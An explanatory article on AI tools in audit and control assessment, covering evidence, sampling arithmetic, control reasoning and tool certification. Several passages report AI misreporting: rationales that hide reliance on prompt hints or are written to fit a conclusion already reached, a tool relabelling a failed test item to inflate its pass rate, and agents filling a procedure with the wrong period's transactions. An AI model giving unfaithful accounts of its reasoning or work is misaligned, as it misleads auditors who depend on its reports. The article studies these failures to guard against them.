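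Some of that evidence will never be among the uploads. An assessor may have to interview the manager, watch part of a review or reperform it, which means carrying out the control independently and comparing the results. Under AS 1105, inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. Observation covers only the moment it takes place, and people may behave differently while someone is watching. In payment card assessments, the PCI Security Standards Council prohibits the use of AI to perform inspections or on-site evaluations, so people must do them.

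The market for SOC 2 reports, in which accountants report on a service provider's controls over security and related matters, shows how making documents too easy to collect can weaken an examination. Software platforms can now connect to a client's systems and pull evidence into a dashboard. Practitioners quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* welcome this as an improvement on dozens of screenshots, but the article also warns that a rushed or overly automated examination may rely too heavily on the client's word. In the same journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the professional body for US accountants describes engagements for different clients that had identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Peer reviewers are to treat an engagement as failing to meet professional standards if the firm has not designed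 its work around the client's own risks.

A worse possibility is that the evidence is fake. A whistleblower has alleged that the compliance startup Delve fabricated evidence of controls and produced fraudulent audit reports, making hundreds of customers appear compliant. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary from May 2026, notes that Delve disputes parts of the claims and that the matter remains unsettled. A matching tool could rate invented evidence as complete, because someone who makes up a document to satisfy a requirement can copy the requirement's wording.

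### Evidence that a client's AI has produced

It is hard to say how often clients fabricate evidence with AI. City AM's *AI-enhanced deception* cites SAP Concur's figure that Google searches for "AI receipts" rose by 340% between September and November 2025. But SAP Concur sells expense-management software, and people search for the phrase for many reasons, including to learn how to catch the fraud. Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the audit firm MHA, told City AM that his firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. That is one firm's impression, and it excludes any forgeries the firm failed to detect.

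Auditors do not have to be experts in authenticating documents. AS 1105 requires them to change their procedures or do more work when conditions suggest that a document may not be authentic, or that someone has altered its terms without telling them. This relies on forgeries leaving signs, and AI can make those signs rarer. For important evidence, it is better not to depend on the document's appearance. An auditor can get the bank balance from the bank, for example. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at ICAEW, suggested to City AM that auditors may need to be present when key pieces of evidence are generated. In the leaver test, the assessor would sit with the administrator, watch the query run and take the export immediately.

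Shaunak has noticed that finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations, summaries and technical papers, including preliminary views on how to account for a transaction. This isn't dishonest, but it removes a useful clue. A muddled explanation used to suggest that the finance team didn't understand the transaction, but now a team that doesn't understand it can use a model to write a clear one. The auditor should treat the paper as management's claim, compare it with the contract, and ask the person who submitted it to explain the difficult points without referring to it. If the auditor's own AI tool also supports the paper's conclusion, that adds little evidence, because both models may well make the same mistake about the accounting rule.

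Sometimes the client's AI has also evaluated the evidence. Many organisations monitor their own compliance, and an assessor may be shown a dashboard on which every requirement is green. The PCI Security Standards Council says that when an entity under assessment uses its own AI tools to monitor and maintain compliance, assessors cannot rely on the AI's assessment of the evidence and must do their own sampling, examinations and interviews. The underlying records are still usable. An assessor may examine the configuration file behind a green mark after establishing where the file came from, but may not count the green mark as a test.

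The council's rule applies to payment card assessments. In financial audit, the treatment depends more on what the client uses the AI for. Crowe's *AI for ICFR*, a consultancy commentary, distinguishes AI that management uses to aid productivity from AI whose output is part of a control or of the evidence for one. The auditor can test the figures in the usual way if a model only helps an accountant word a variance report, but if it decides which transactions need a person's approval, its errors are failures of the control. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, advises that the audit team may need to test the controls around AI that clients use to produce estimates, journal entries or classifications.

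### Electronic information from outside the company

A document from a reliable outside source can also change before it reaches the auditor. For example, a supplier emails an invoice to a company, which stores it and gives the audit team a copy months later. The invoice came from outside, but the company could have altered it. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company received from external sources and then gave to its auditor, such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders.

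The paragraph requires the auditor first to understand the source of the information and how the company received, maintained and processed it, including any modifications. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information, and evaluate the effect, or test the company's controls over receiving, maintaining and processing it. The rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for companies that report by calendar year, it first applies to the audit of fiscal 2026.

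Audit firms found the requirement unclear. In a July 2025 letter, the CAQ told the PCAOB that oral discussions with its staff were not enough, and asked for guidance or targeted amendments. The PCAOB responded that September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). Auditors may now skip the separate testing in the second part if they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable for the audit. They must base that conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of their other procedures. They must still understand the source and the process, as the first part requires.

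In one example from the PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (October 2025), an auditor tests many small operating expenses against suppliers' PDF invoices. The risk is low, no single invoice matters much, and the company stores the files as it receives them. The auditor therefore concludes that harmful modification is no more than a remote possibility and does no separate testing. This reasoning is sensible for small invoices from many unrelated suppliers, but it would be much weaker for one large invoice that determines whether the company made a profit, particularly now that altering a PDF takes so little skill.

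In another of the PCAOB staff's examples, an auditor uses software to compare all settled sales with cash receipts from a bank feed. The company's accounting system has converted the feed into another format, so the auditor must still test the receipts, even though the comparison covers every transaction. One way is to compare a selection of them with bank statements that the auditor has already found reliable. Without such testing, a perfect match would show only that two sets of records in the company's system agree.

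Paragraph .10A does not cover information that the company produces itself, such as the list of leavers. Under an older requirement in AS 1105, the auditor must test the accuracy and completeness of that information, or the controls over them, and consider whether it is precise and detailed enough. CalCPA makes the same point about data that an auditor feeds into an automated tool. Picking names from the leaver list and finding them in the payroll records shows that those people existed and left. To learn whether anyone is missing from the list, the auditor has to start from the payroll records, pick people whose pay stopped during the year, and look for them on the list.

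## Drafting the reasoning that a control is effective

Even a file with no evidence gaps needs an argument that leads from the evidence to a conclusion. An AI tool can write one in seconds, but it usually has documents to support only some of the steps.

Consider a control against a common fraud, in which an impostor emails a company in a supplier's name and asks it to send future payments to a new bank account. Before anyone changes the account details, a clerk must call the supplier on a number already on file and log the call. A supervisor then approves the change. The company made 1,200 such changes during the year, and the assessor has to decide whether the control was effective.

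### From objective to conclusion

The assessor starts with the control's objective, which here is to keep payments from going to impostors. If the objective were only to document each change, a complete log would be enough.

The auditor next assesses the control's design, which would fail if the policy let the clerk call a phone number from the email, because the impostor would answer. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting at US public companies, a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge design. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one change from the request to the payment and questions the staff along the way.

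To test whether the control operated, the assessor defines the population and draws a sample. The clerk's call log does not include changes made without a call, and, as with the list of leavers, the assessor cannot find the omissions from the log alone. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, the assessor needs a source that includes those changes, such as the supplier system's record of changed accounts.

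For each sampled change, the assessor checks the phone company's records for a call to the old number before the change took effect. The PCAOB ranks tests by the evidence they ordinarily give, from weakest to strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and reperformance. Checking phone records is inspection. To reperform the control, the assessor would call the suppliers and ask whether they had requested the change.

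If a call is missing, the assessor finds out why, considers whether another control would have caught an impostor, and only then reaches a conclusion. A tool can draft text for every step of this reasoning, but it usually lacks facts that a person has to establish.

| Link | What a tool can draft | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A statement of the risk, taken from the policy | Which frauds the payments team has actually faced |
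| Design | An account of the prescribed steps and any that are missing | What the clerk does when nobody answers the phone |
| Population | A count of the changes, with any gaps in dates or numbering | Whether staff can change an account by another route |
| Sample | A random selection, with a record of how the software made it | Whether anyone replaced an awkward item afterwards |
| Test | A comparison of calls, numbers and times | What the clerk asked, and whether the answers proved anything |
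| Deviations | A list of changes with no matching call | Whether the call or only its record is missing |
| Causes | Several possible explanations | The true one |
| Compensating controls | Candidates from the company's list of controls | Whether those controls worked and would have caught the problem |
| Conclusion | Wording that matches the recorded results | How far to trust management's explanations |

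Interviews supply many of these facts. The PCAOB expects an auditor doing a walkthrough to ask probing questions that go beyond the single transaction being followed. If the auditor asks what happens when a supplier doesn't answer the phone, the clerk might admit to replying to the email instead. No document describes this habit, so a tool that reads every document will still miss it. The auditor must also determine whether the person performing the control has the competence and authority to perform it. A training record shows that the clerk attended a course, but not whether the clerk would stand up to a caller claiming to be the supplier's finance director.

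Assessors learn other facts by watching people work. An assessor who sits with the payments team may see the clerk approve a change with the supervisor's password, while the system records two different users. The PCAOB notes that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. It gives management's philosophy and operating style as an example of a control that leaves no documents.

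An assessor's knowledge of the managers is even harder to give to a tool. An assessor who remembers that the finance director explained away a similar failure last year will be more suspicious of this year's explanation. Uploading the team's interview notes should improve the draft, but the notes contain only what someone chose to write down.

### What a sample of 25 can support

Suppose the assessor tests 25 of the 1,200 changes and finds no deviations. The control may still have failed elsewhere, so the assessor calculates an upper limit on the deviation rate. If *n* is the sample size and *k* the number of deviations found, the limit *p* at 90% confidence solves

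P(*k* or fewer deviations in *n* items) = Σ<sub>*i*=0…*k*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = 0.10

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. In words, *p* is the deviation rate at which a sample would look this good or better only 10% of the time.

With no deviations, the equation reduces to (1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup> = 0.10, so *p* = 1 − 0.10<sup>1/25</sup>, or about 8.8%. With one deviation it becomes (1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup> + 25*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>24</sup> = 0.10, and the limit rises to about 14.7%. Larger samples give lower limits.

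| Deviations found | 25 items | 45 items | 78 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 14.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 19.9% | 11.4% | 6.7% |

The assessor compares the limit with the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would still support the planned reliance on the control. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable for an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control and plans no other tests of it. For an auditor who plans to rely on it less, or to test it in other ways, 10% or more might be reasonable. A sample of 25 with no deviations therefore supports a tolerable rate of 10% but not 5%.

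Auditors of US federal bodies can take sample sizes from GAO/CIGIE's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which the Government Accountability Office publishes with a council of inspectors general. At 90% confidence and a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, a sample of 45 items may contain no deviations, and a sample of 78 may contain one. An auditor who expected low control risk and finds one deviation in 45 items may reassess the risk as moderate. An auditor who finds two should conclude that the control is not operating effectively.

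A drafted conclusion can easily rely on the wrong rate. With one deviation in a sample of 25, the figure to compare with a tolerable rate of 5% is the upper limit of 14.7%, not the sample rate of 4%, which would look acceptable. Language models are also often weak at arithmetic, and the FRC recommends giving them a computational tool. It is safer to calculate the limit with ordinary software and use the model to put it into words.

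Assessors may also be tempted to keep testing until the result improves. After one deviation in 45, an assessor might test 33 more items, find nothing, and claim the result for one deviation in 78. GAO/CIGIE tell auditors not to evaluate an extended sample from the same tables. If the true deviation rate is 5%, a sample of 45 has a 9.9% chance of containing no deviations, and allowing a second attempt after one deviation raises the chance of passing to 14.3%. AI makes extra tests easier to run, so this temptation may well grow.

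The formula assumes random selection from a complete population. If the client chose the 25 changes, the 8.8% limit has no statistical basis, and if urgent changes went through a separate screen that the list doesn't cover, the limit doesn't apply to them. The PCAOB also accepts haphazard selection, but an assessor who picks items that way cannot use the formula to measure the uncertainty. Population size matters less. The formula slightly overstates the limit for small populations, but GAO/CIGIE consider the effect generally small unless the sample exceeds 10% of the population, and here it is about 2% (25 of 1,200).

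The calculation also assumes that the test detects every deviation in the sample. If the test catches only half of them, the limit on the true deviation rate is about 17.6%. The PCAOB calls this kind of uncertainty nonsampling risk and points out that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement.

A single upper limit on the deviation rate for the whole year can hide a period when the control worked poorly. Suppose a new clerk took over in October and only six of the sampled changes came after that. Even if all six are clean, the upper limit for the new clerk's work is 32%. An AI tool without the staff list can't identify those six as a group to assess separately.

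### Deviations, causes and compensating controls

Now suppose the assessor finds no record of a call for one of the 25 changes. GAO/CIGIE require the auditor to count an item as a deviation if neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative is possible. A tool may instead label the item "unable to test" and report that 24 out of 24 passed, which would put the limit at 9.1% rather than 14.7%. But if the test doesn't apply to an item, for example because the company cancelled the change before it took effect, the assessor examines a replacement.

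When the log has a blank where a check with the supplier should be recorded, the assessor's next step depends on the cause. The clerk may have forgotten. If a temporary worker covered the job for two weeks in August, every change in those two weeks is suspect. If a manager told the clerk not to bother the supplier, the assessor may be looking at fraud. The blank looks the same in all three cases, and a model can write a convincing explanation based on any of them, so somebody has to ask the clerk.

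The team may then look for a compensating control, which would limit the damage when the first control fails. Under the PCAOB's standard, the compensating control must be precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material, or large enough to matter to users of the accounts. A monthly review of payments above $100,000 would miss 40 diverted payments of $20,000 each, a total of $800,000. A tool can find that review in the company's list of controls and cite it as a safeguard without taking into account the threshold or the fact that nobody has tested whether the review took place.

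Even if no impostor was paid, the control may also be deficient. The PCAOB judges the severity of a deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and by how large that misstatement could be, regardless of whether one actually occurred.

### Typical errors in the reasoning

When a draft treats a policy as proof of practice, the error is often just a change of grammar. For example, the policy reads "the clerk must call the supplier", but the draft reads "the clerk calls the supplier", which presents a rule as a finding. A reviewer can check whether a test supports each such statement about what staff do.

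Finding a deviation in the sample is some evidence that there are more, even if it has an innocent explanation, as deviations usually do. If only one of the 1,200 changes had lacked a call, a random sample of 25 would have had about a 2% chance of including it. When auditors test amounts rather than controls, GAO/CIGIE lets them treat a misstatement as unrepresentative only on "highly persuasive" evidence. They must also check that the same type of misstatement doesn't exist elsewhere in the population and get the audit director's approval. A draft that calls a missed call isolated because the clerk was on leave falls well short of that standard, and it doesn't explain who made the calls on the clerk's other days off.

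Inferring from silence means treating "we found no complaints" as "there were no complaints", which is a mistake unless the search would have found any complaints that existed. Suppliers who aren't paid usually complain, so an absence of complaints could be good evidence that they were paid, but not if complaints go to a mailbox that the tool never searched. For a similar reason, the PCAOB says auditors should not report that they found no deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, because the audit doesn't give assurance that they have identified all such deficiencies.

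The last error is wording a conclusion with more certainty than the evidence supports. "The control operated effectively throughout the year" is too strong if the assessor tested 25 changes from January to September. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, such as "We found no deviations in a random sample of 25 changes made from January to September. At 90% confidence, the deviation rate for that period was no more than 8.8%." The PCAOB requires the auditor to decide what further evidence is needed for the remaining months. The FRC treats overconfidence as a form of faulty reasoning, and warns that a model combining the work of other components may invent a conclusion and attribute it to one of them. It suggests prompting the tool to flag uncertain parts of its output, but such flags are no substitute for a calculated limit on the deviation rate.

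### Controls judged one at a time

Even if the reasoning about each control is sound, the overall conclusion can be wrong, as in the FRC's example of a tool that rates controls separately and overlooks the weaknesses they share. Under the payment controls, the clerk calls the number in the supplier file, the supervisor approves the change after seeing the logged call, and each month an accountant compares payments with the supplier file. A tool could reasonably rate all three controls as well designed, but they all depend on the supplier file being correct. Suppose an employee working with the impostor changes the phone number in the file a week before the request. The clerk then calls the impostor, the supervisor sees a properly logged call, and the accountant finds that the payment matches the file, so the money goes to the impostor even though all three followed the procedure.

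Shared weaknesses can matter more than the quality of each control. If three independent controls each miss 10% of fraudulent requests, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same file, and all fail in the 2% of cases where someone has corrupted it, together they miss about 21 in 1,000. Rating each control separately would not reveal this difference.

The auditor of a US public company gives an opinion on internal control as a whole, not on each control. The PCAOB therefore asks whether controls are interdependent or redundant, and warns that several deficiencies affecting the same account may together amount to a material weakness even if each is less severe. If two or more controls have to work together to affect a risk, the PCAOB treats them as a single procedure. Suppose one sampled change lacks a call and another lacks the supervisor's approval.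 A draft that treats the two steps separately will show one deviation and a limit of 14.7% for each, but the combined procedure has two deviations and a limit of 19.9%.

The FRC describes a more general version of the problem, in which a system produces coherent outputs at each step but never combines them into one that achieves the task. It suggests adding a separate synthesis step or testing the final output against the original goal. Synthesis needs more than a list of ratings, which no longer show that all three payment controls use the same file. It is better to have the tool list the data, people and systems that each control depends on, then look for entries that appear more than once. A language model should do this well if someone has documented the dependencies, but the list will omit undocumented ones, such as a shared password.

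### Why a fluent rationale may not explain the answer

Many language models can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The FRC suggests including the chain of thought, with references to the information considered, to help auditors interpret a tool's output correctly. The references are useful, but it is less clear that the steps explain how the model reached its answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer.

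In a common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question and see whether the model follows it and mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews this work, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. An audit prompt can easily contain a hint, such as last year's workpaper ending with "effective" or a request to explain why the control is effective. The tool may follow the hint but write a rationale that refers only to this year's evidence.

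*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that a model may keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A page of careful-looking analysis may therefore have had no influence on the conclusion, so its length isn't reassuring.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites research from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier research showed that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and one comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful than others. That comparison used only one type of hint, in which the prompt suggests what the user believes, on a standard set of multiple-choice questions. None of this research involved audit work. A model probably needs its intermediate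 steps to work through a complicated set of deviations, but it may not need them to conclude that a control is effective when the file is tidy.

*Lie to Me* also reports that a model's internal reasoning trace may be more faithful than its visible output. If so, the polished paragraph in the workpaper could be a poorer guide to how the model reached its conclusion than the rough reasoning trace.

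An assessor can test a rationale by changing the facts. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factors given as decisive in a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a draft bases its conclusion on the phone records, the assessor can remove the calls for five of the 25 changes from a copy of the file and run the tool again. If the tool still concludes that the control was effective, the phone records did not determine the answer. If the conclusion changes, the test shows that the tool responds to those records, but not that it weighed them correctly.

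Even a faithful rationale can be wrong. The grading instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual pieces of reasoning, count reasoning as faithful if it truthfully represents a flawed but genuine process. So the assessor has to check whether the evidence supports each step in the draft's argument, however the model arrived at it. GAO/CIGIE require documentation that lets an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the conclusions and the significant judgements behind them. If the model produced the rationale to fit an answer it had already reached, that documentation may describe a judgement that nobody made.

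### The case for drafting with AI

People also write conclusions that their evidence does not support. The PCAOB (2013) reported on inspections of 309 combined audits of accounts and internal control. Inspectors found that in 46 of them (15%), the firm had issued its opinion on internal control without sufficient appropriate evidence. The inspections took place in 2010, before firms could have used generative AI.

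AI could help most with the documentation. For each test that uses sampling, GAO/CIGIE require a record of the method, the sample size and how the auditor determined it, the checks that the population was complete, how the auditor selected the sample, the items tested, and the results and conclusions. A preparer working on the 40th control of the week may forget to record the completeness check. A tool can include every heading and leave a visible blank where the file contains no information. The FRC recommends fixed rules for outputs, such as citing sources and keeping numbers consistent. Ordinary software could then apply the consistency rule and reject a draft that has one deviation in its table and none in its conclusion.

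A shared prompt can make conclusions more consistent, because every team starts with the same tolerable rate and the same definition of a deviation. But a mistake in the prompt will reach every engagement that uses it. A model can also give different answers to the same request, so the FRC suggests running a task several times, or using different models, and then choosing or combining the best answers. Disagreement between the answers can show the assessor where the judgement is difficult.

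Coverage may be the strongest argument for using such a tool. Suppose the clerk's replacement made 20 changes in August without calling anyone. A random sample of 25 from the full 1,200 would miss all 20 about two times in three. A tool that compares every change with the phone records but recognises only 70% of missing calls would be expected to flag about 14 of them, and their dates would show that the problem arose in August. The FRC allows a firm to tolerate a higher risk of deficient output if the procedure still reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion by more than the alternatives would.

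These benefits are plausible, but there is little public evidence for them. The FRC expects AI to improve the quality and efficiency of audit work, but the worked examples in its guidance don't measure how often AI-drafted conclusions about a control are correct.

Firms can get some of the benefit with less risk by asking for a critical draft as well as a favourable one. The FRC notes that a model can usefully review its own earlier output if the prompt gives it different priorities. The prompt could ask for the best case that the control failed, with a reference for each point. The PCAOB observes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is, so one well-documented failure in the critical draft may outweigh several pages of the favourable one.

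## Testing a tool before assessors rely on it

A firm that wants its teams to use AI drafts has to find out how often the drafts are wrong, and in which direction. Many audit firms do this through tool certification, an internal process for testing and approving a tool for a stated use. This is separate from the certificates that outside bodies award to organisations for meeting a standard. The UK quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, requires audit firms to have reasonable assurance that their engagements follow professional standards, and the FRC presents certification as a common response to that requirement.

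### Approving a tool for one use

The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, since a model that reliably finds renewal dates in leases may be poor at judging deviations. The firm decides how broadly to define the use. Defining it as "reading contracts" would require one long certification, while narrower uses such as "finding renewal dates in property leases" would each require a short one, and the firm would need many more of them.

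Certification usually covers what goes into the tool, how it is built and what comes out. The inputs are the model's training data, the prompts, and any sources the tool draws on while it runs. A firm can rarely examine the training data, because model vendors may not share it. It can check the prompts in its own library for clarity and precision, but not the ones auditors will write themselves. It can also check whether the sources are complete, accurate and relevant. The less of this the firm can examine, the more it may need to test the tool or review its output.

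The firm may also be unable to inspect components it bought, but it can still test them. For a University of Washington master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, Bhaladhare (2026) built a tool that scores controls from 0 to 5 using uploaded evidence. In the first trial, the software sent three Word files to the model as raw binary data, and the model gave none of them more than 2. Their actual contents supported scores of 3, 3 and 4. The low scores came from the file handling, not the model's judgement, and a test that used only PDFs would have missed the problem.

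Because so much about a language model is hidden, tests of its output may matter more than they would for ordinary software. The FRC lists ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of cases and cases aimed at known weaknesses, such as overconfidence. In its contract-selection example, the firm also includes deliberately ambiguous cases to see whether the tool refers them to a person. A test set for the control over suppliers' bank details, under which a clerk must call the supplier before changing an account, might include these:

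| Case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25 changes, one of them with no matching call | One deviation |
| Edge | No supplier changed its account during the period | No conclusion about operation |
| Diverse | A call log in Polish with unfamiliar date formats | The same result as for the English log |
| Ambiguous | A log entry that reads "spoke to supplier" and gives no number | Referral to a person |
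| Known weakness | A file with the policy but no records of calls | A statement that the evidence is insufficient |

The firm should settle the correct answers and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, because a team that chooses the mark afterwards might accept a near miss. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a tool that rates the design of controls, though the results are still pending. While planning the test, the team found that the original design had the model score its own hallucinations. In a separate test on drafting credit memos, full approval required the tool to find more than 80% of the relevant items. Gemini 2.5, now an old model, found exactly 80% and received only conditional approval.

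Whether a tool's errors are tolerable depends on their number and seriousness, how auditors will use the output, and how closely they will review it. Before full certification, a firm may release the tool to a few teams, which often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside it. This protects the audits and lets the firm compare the tool with ordinary work on real clients.

### Precision, recall and false assurance

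A tool that rates controls can make two kinds of mistake. It can call an effective control ineffective, which costs the team some extra work, or it can call an ineffective control effective, which may leave a false conclusion in the report. If the tool's task is to flag ineffective controls, precision is the share of its flags that are right, and recall is the share of ineffective controls that it flags:

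precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of ineffective controls that the tool flags, *FP* the number of effective controls that it flags, and *FN* the number of ineffective controls that it calls effective. Readers of a published score need to know which answer counts as positive, because if it is "effective", then wrongly calling a control effective lowers precision instead of recall.

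*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) explains that a conservative system tends to gain precision but lose recall, and an aggressive one tends to do the reverse. Suppose a firm tries two tools on 200 controls, 20 of which are ineffective.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective controls flagged | 12 | 19 |
| Ineffective controls called effective | 8 | 1 |
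| Effective controls flagged | 4 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Precision | 75% | 63% |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |

Each tool makes 12 errors, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But Tool B passes seven fewer failed controls than Tool A and raises seven more wrong flags. If each wrong flag takes two hours to clear, Tool B adds 14 hours of work, which would be worthwhile for most engagements.

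A tool that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall alone can mislead. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested four models on finding faults in backtests, which are trials of a trading strategy on past data. Three found every fault, but their results on clean cases differed by as much as 79 percentage points.

A poor tool can score well when most of the test cases have the same answer. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025) asked models whether passages in company reports met accounting requirements, and compared the answers with those of auditors at PwC Germany. In the sample for the international accounting standards, the auditors had answered "no" to 82 of 100 requirements, so a tool that always answered "no" would have been right 82% of the time. Its F1, which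 combines precision and recall, would have been at least 74%, averaged across the answers. GPT-4's F1 averaged about 72% across eight prompts. That model dates from 2023, so its score is out of date, but any firm can make the same comparison on its own test set.

### Selecting contracts without checking each one

The FRC's contract-selection tool scores sales contracts for the risk of misstated revenue, and the auditor tests those that score above a threshold without reviewing each classification. Some signs of risk are unambiguous, such as the word "refund" or a contract term longer than a set limit. Others need judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually, and the model assesses each of these with a separate prompt. The score weights the signs by how strongly they indicate risk.

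The firm tests each prompt separately, then the whole tool on contracts that vary in sector, terminology and number of risk signs. Accounting and audit specialists help set the weights. The certification team then tries real and invented combinations of signs to see whether the right ones exceed the threshold.

The firm can do without contract-by-contract review because the tool only selects contracts for the auditor to examine closely, and its output includes no conclusions about revenue. If the tool selects a harmless contract, the auditor loses some time but reaches no false conclusion. The firm also knows how much assurance it needs from this procedure, given its other work on revenue, and how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts. It can use this information to judge how good the selection has to be, with other ways of choosing risky items as a benchmark.

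The firm can allow for the tool's errors by adjusting the threshold. Suppose 40 of a client's 500 contracts are higher risk. With a threshold of 60 points, the tool selects 50 contracts, including 28 of the higher-risk ones, so its recall is 70%. With a threshold of 40 points, it selects 110 contracts, including 36 of the higher-risk ones, and recall rises to 90%. The auditor tests 60 more contracts to catch eight more higher-risk ones.

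Since nobody corrects the individual classifications, the FRC reasons that the tool's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance in use. That makes the quality of the tests especially important, because the auditor may never open a risky contract that scores below the threshold. The firm limits the tool to suitable engagements and has the auditor consider whether the selection fits their understanding of the company. It also tells auditors testing the selected contracts to watch for signs that the others are riskier than expected. Those signs may appear only in the contracts that nobody opens, so testing a few unselected contracts at random would also help.

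### Stronger tests, lighter review

Under the FRC's general principle, a firm may review output less extensively if the tool consistently does well in testing and staff know how to use it. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing gives the firm less confidence, and more extensive review may be appropriate. Testing can save time. Two hours of review on each of 1,000 engagements takes 2,000 hours, so if 300 hours of testing allowed a firm to halve the review, it would save 700 hours.

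A tool's performance in testing may not carry over to the next client, who may not resemble the test cases. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) found that a tool's performance differed between two real organisations. The tool judged how fully each organisation's written policies covered 1,007 security controls from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue. Two security researchers supplied the reference answers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tool's F1 score was 88.5% for the first organisation and 82.3% for the second. With Mistral, a much smaller model, the tool did better on the second organisation, scoring 66.6% against 47.1% for the first. Both models are old, and current ones may do better. The study also covered only written policies, not how the controls operated.

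A tool's favourable ratings can be much less reliable at a client with more control failures than the test set, even if the tool works exactly as it did in testing. Tool A rated 184 of the 200 test controls effective and was wrong about eight of them, or 4.3%. Suppose the next client has 60 ineffective controls out of 200, and the tool catches the same proportion of them and raises false alarms at the same rate. It will rate about 161 controls effective and be wrong about 24 of them, or 15%.

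A tool's test results also depend on the choice of cases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a general study of AI evaluation, reports that in one condition an automated scorer's measured precision was 66.7% on a sample of hard cases and 95.8% (23 correct flags out of 24) on a representative sample. A firm should therefore report results for ordinary and difficult cases separately, because a combined figure varies with how many of each the test included.

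Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a tool catches all 20 failed controls in a test, the formula used earlier for deviations gives an upper limit of 10.9% on its miss rate, at 90% confidence. It would have to catch 45 out of 45 to bring the limit down to 5%. These limits also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the tool will be used on, which a hand-built set is not.

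Saha and Shukla recommend evaluating a tool on the policies of the organisation where assessors will use it. An audit team could similarly work through some of a new client's items by hand before seeing the tool's answers. This reduces the time saved, but it tests the assumption that justified lighter review.

### What current models score

The most relevant public results for current models come from the benchmark by Huang and colleagues. Eleven models each completed 45 audit workpapers eight times. Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers, and each workpaper had about ten scored checks. The table shows the results for six of the models.

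| Model | Workpapers passing every check | Average share of checks passed | Cost per workpaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 95.8% | $3.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.8% | 94.8% | $6.49 |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.2% | 91.1% | $1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.2% | 89.4% | $0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.6% | 91.0% | $2.96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 87.9% | $1.80 |

The first two columns of figures differ because each workpaper has several chances to contain an error. Many investment memos contained an error for the same reason, although few of their claims were wrong. Ten independent checks, each with a 95.8% chance of passing, would all pass only about 65% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise that a tool passes 96% of checks even if it gets something wrong in nearly a third of its workpapers.

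Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 tasks (44.4%). If every attempt on every task had the same independent 69% chance of success, the figure would be only about 5%, so the model's failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. A firm might be able to certify it for some kinds of workpaper and not others, but only after running each test several times.

Auditors who examined the failures found some that affected the strength of the evidence. Agents compared amounts owed by customers with a cash report that the client had prepared, when they should have used bank statements. Some checked only the most obvious document and concluded that the information didn't exist. Others filled in a procedure on events after the year end with transactions from during the year, because the file held nothing later. A careful preparer would have left the procedure open and explained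 why.

In a separate test, models corrected workpapers that already contained answers. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share that passed every check from 28.9% to 62.2%, but some workpapers scored lower after a model corrected them. This supports using a model as an extra reviewer but not as the final one.

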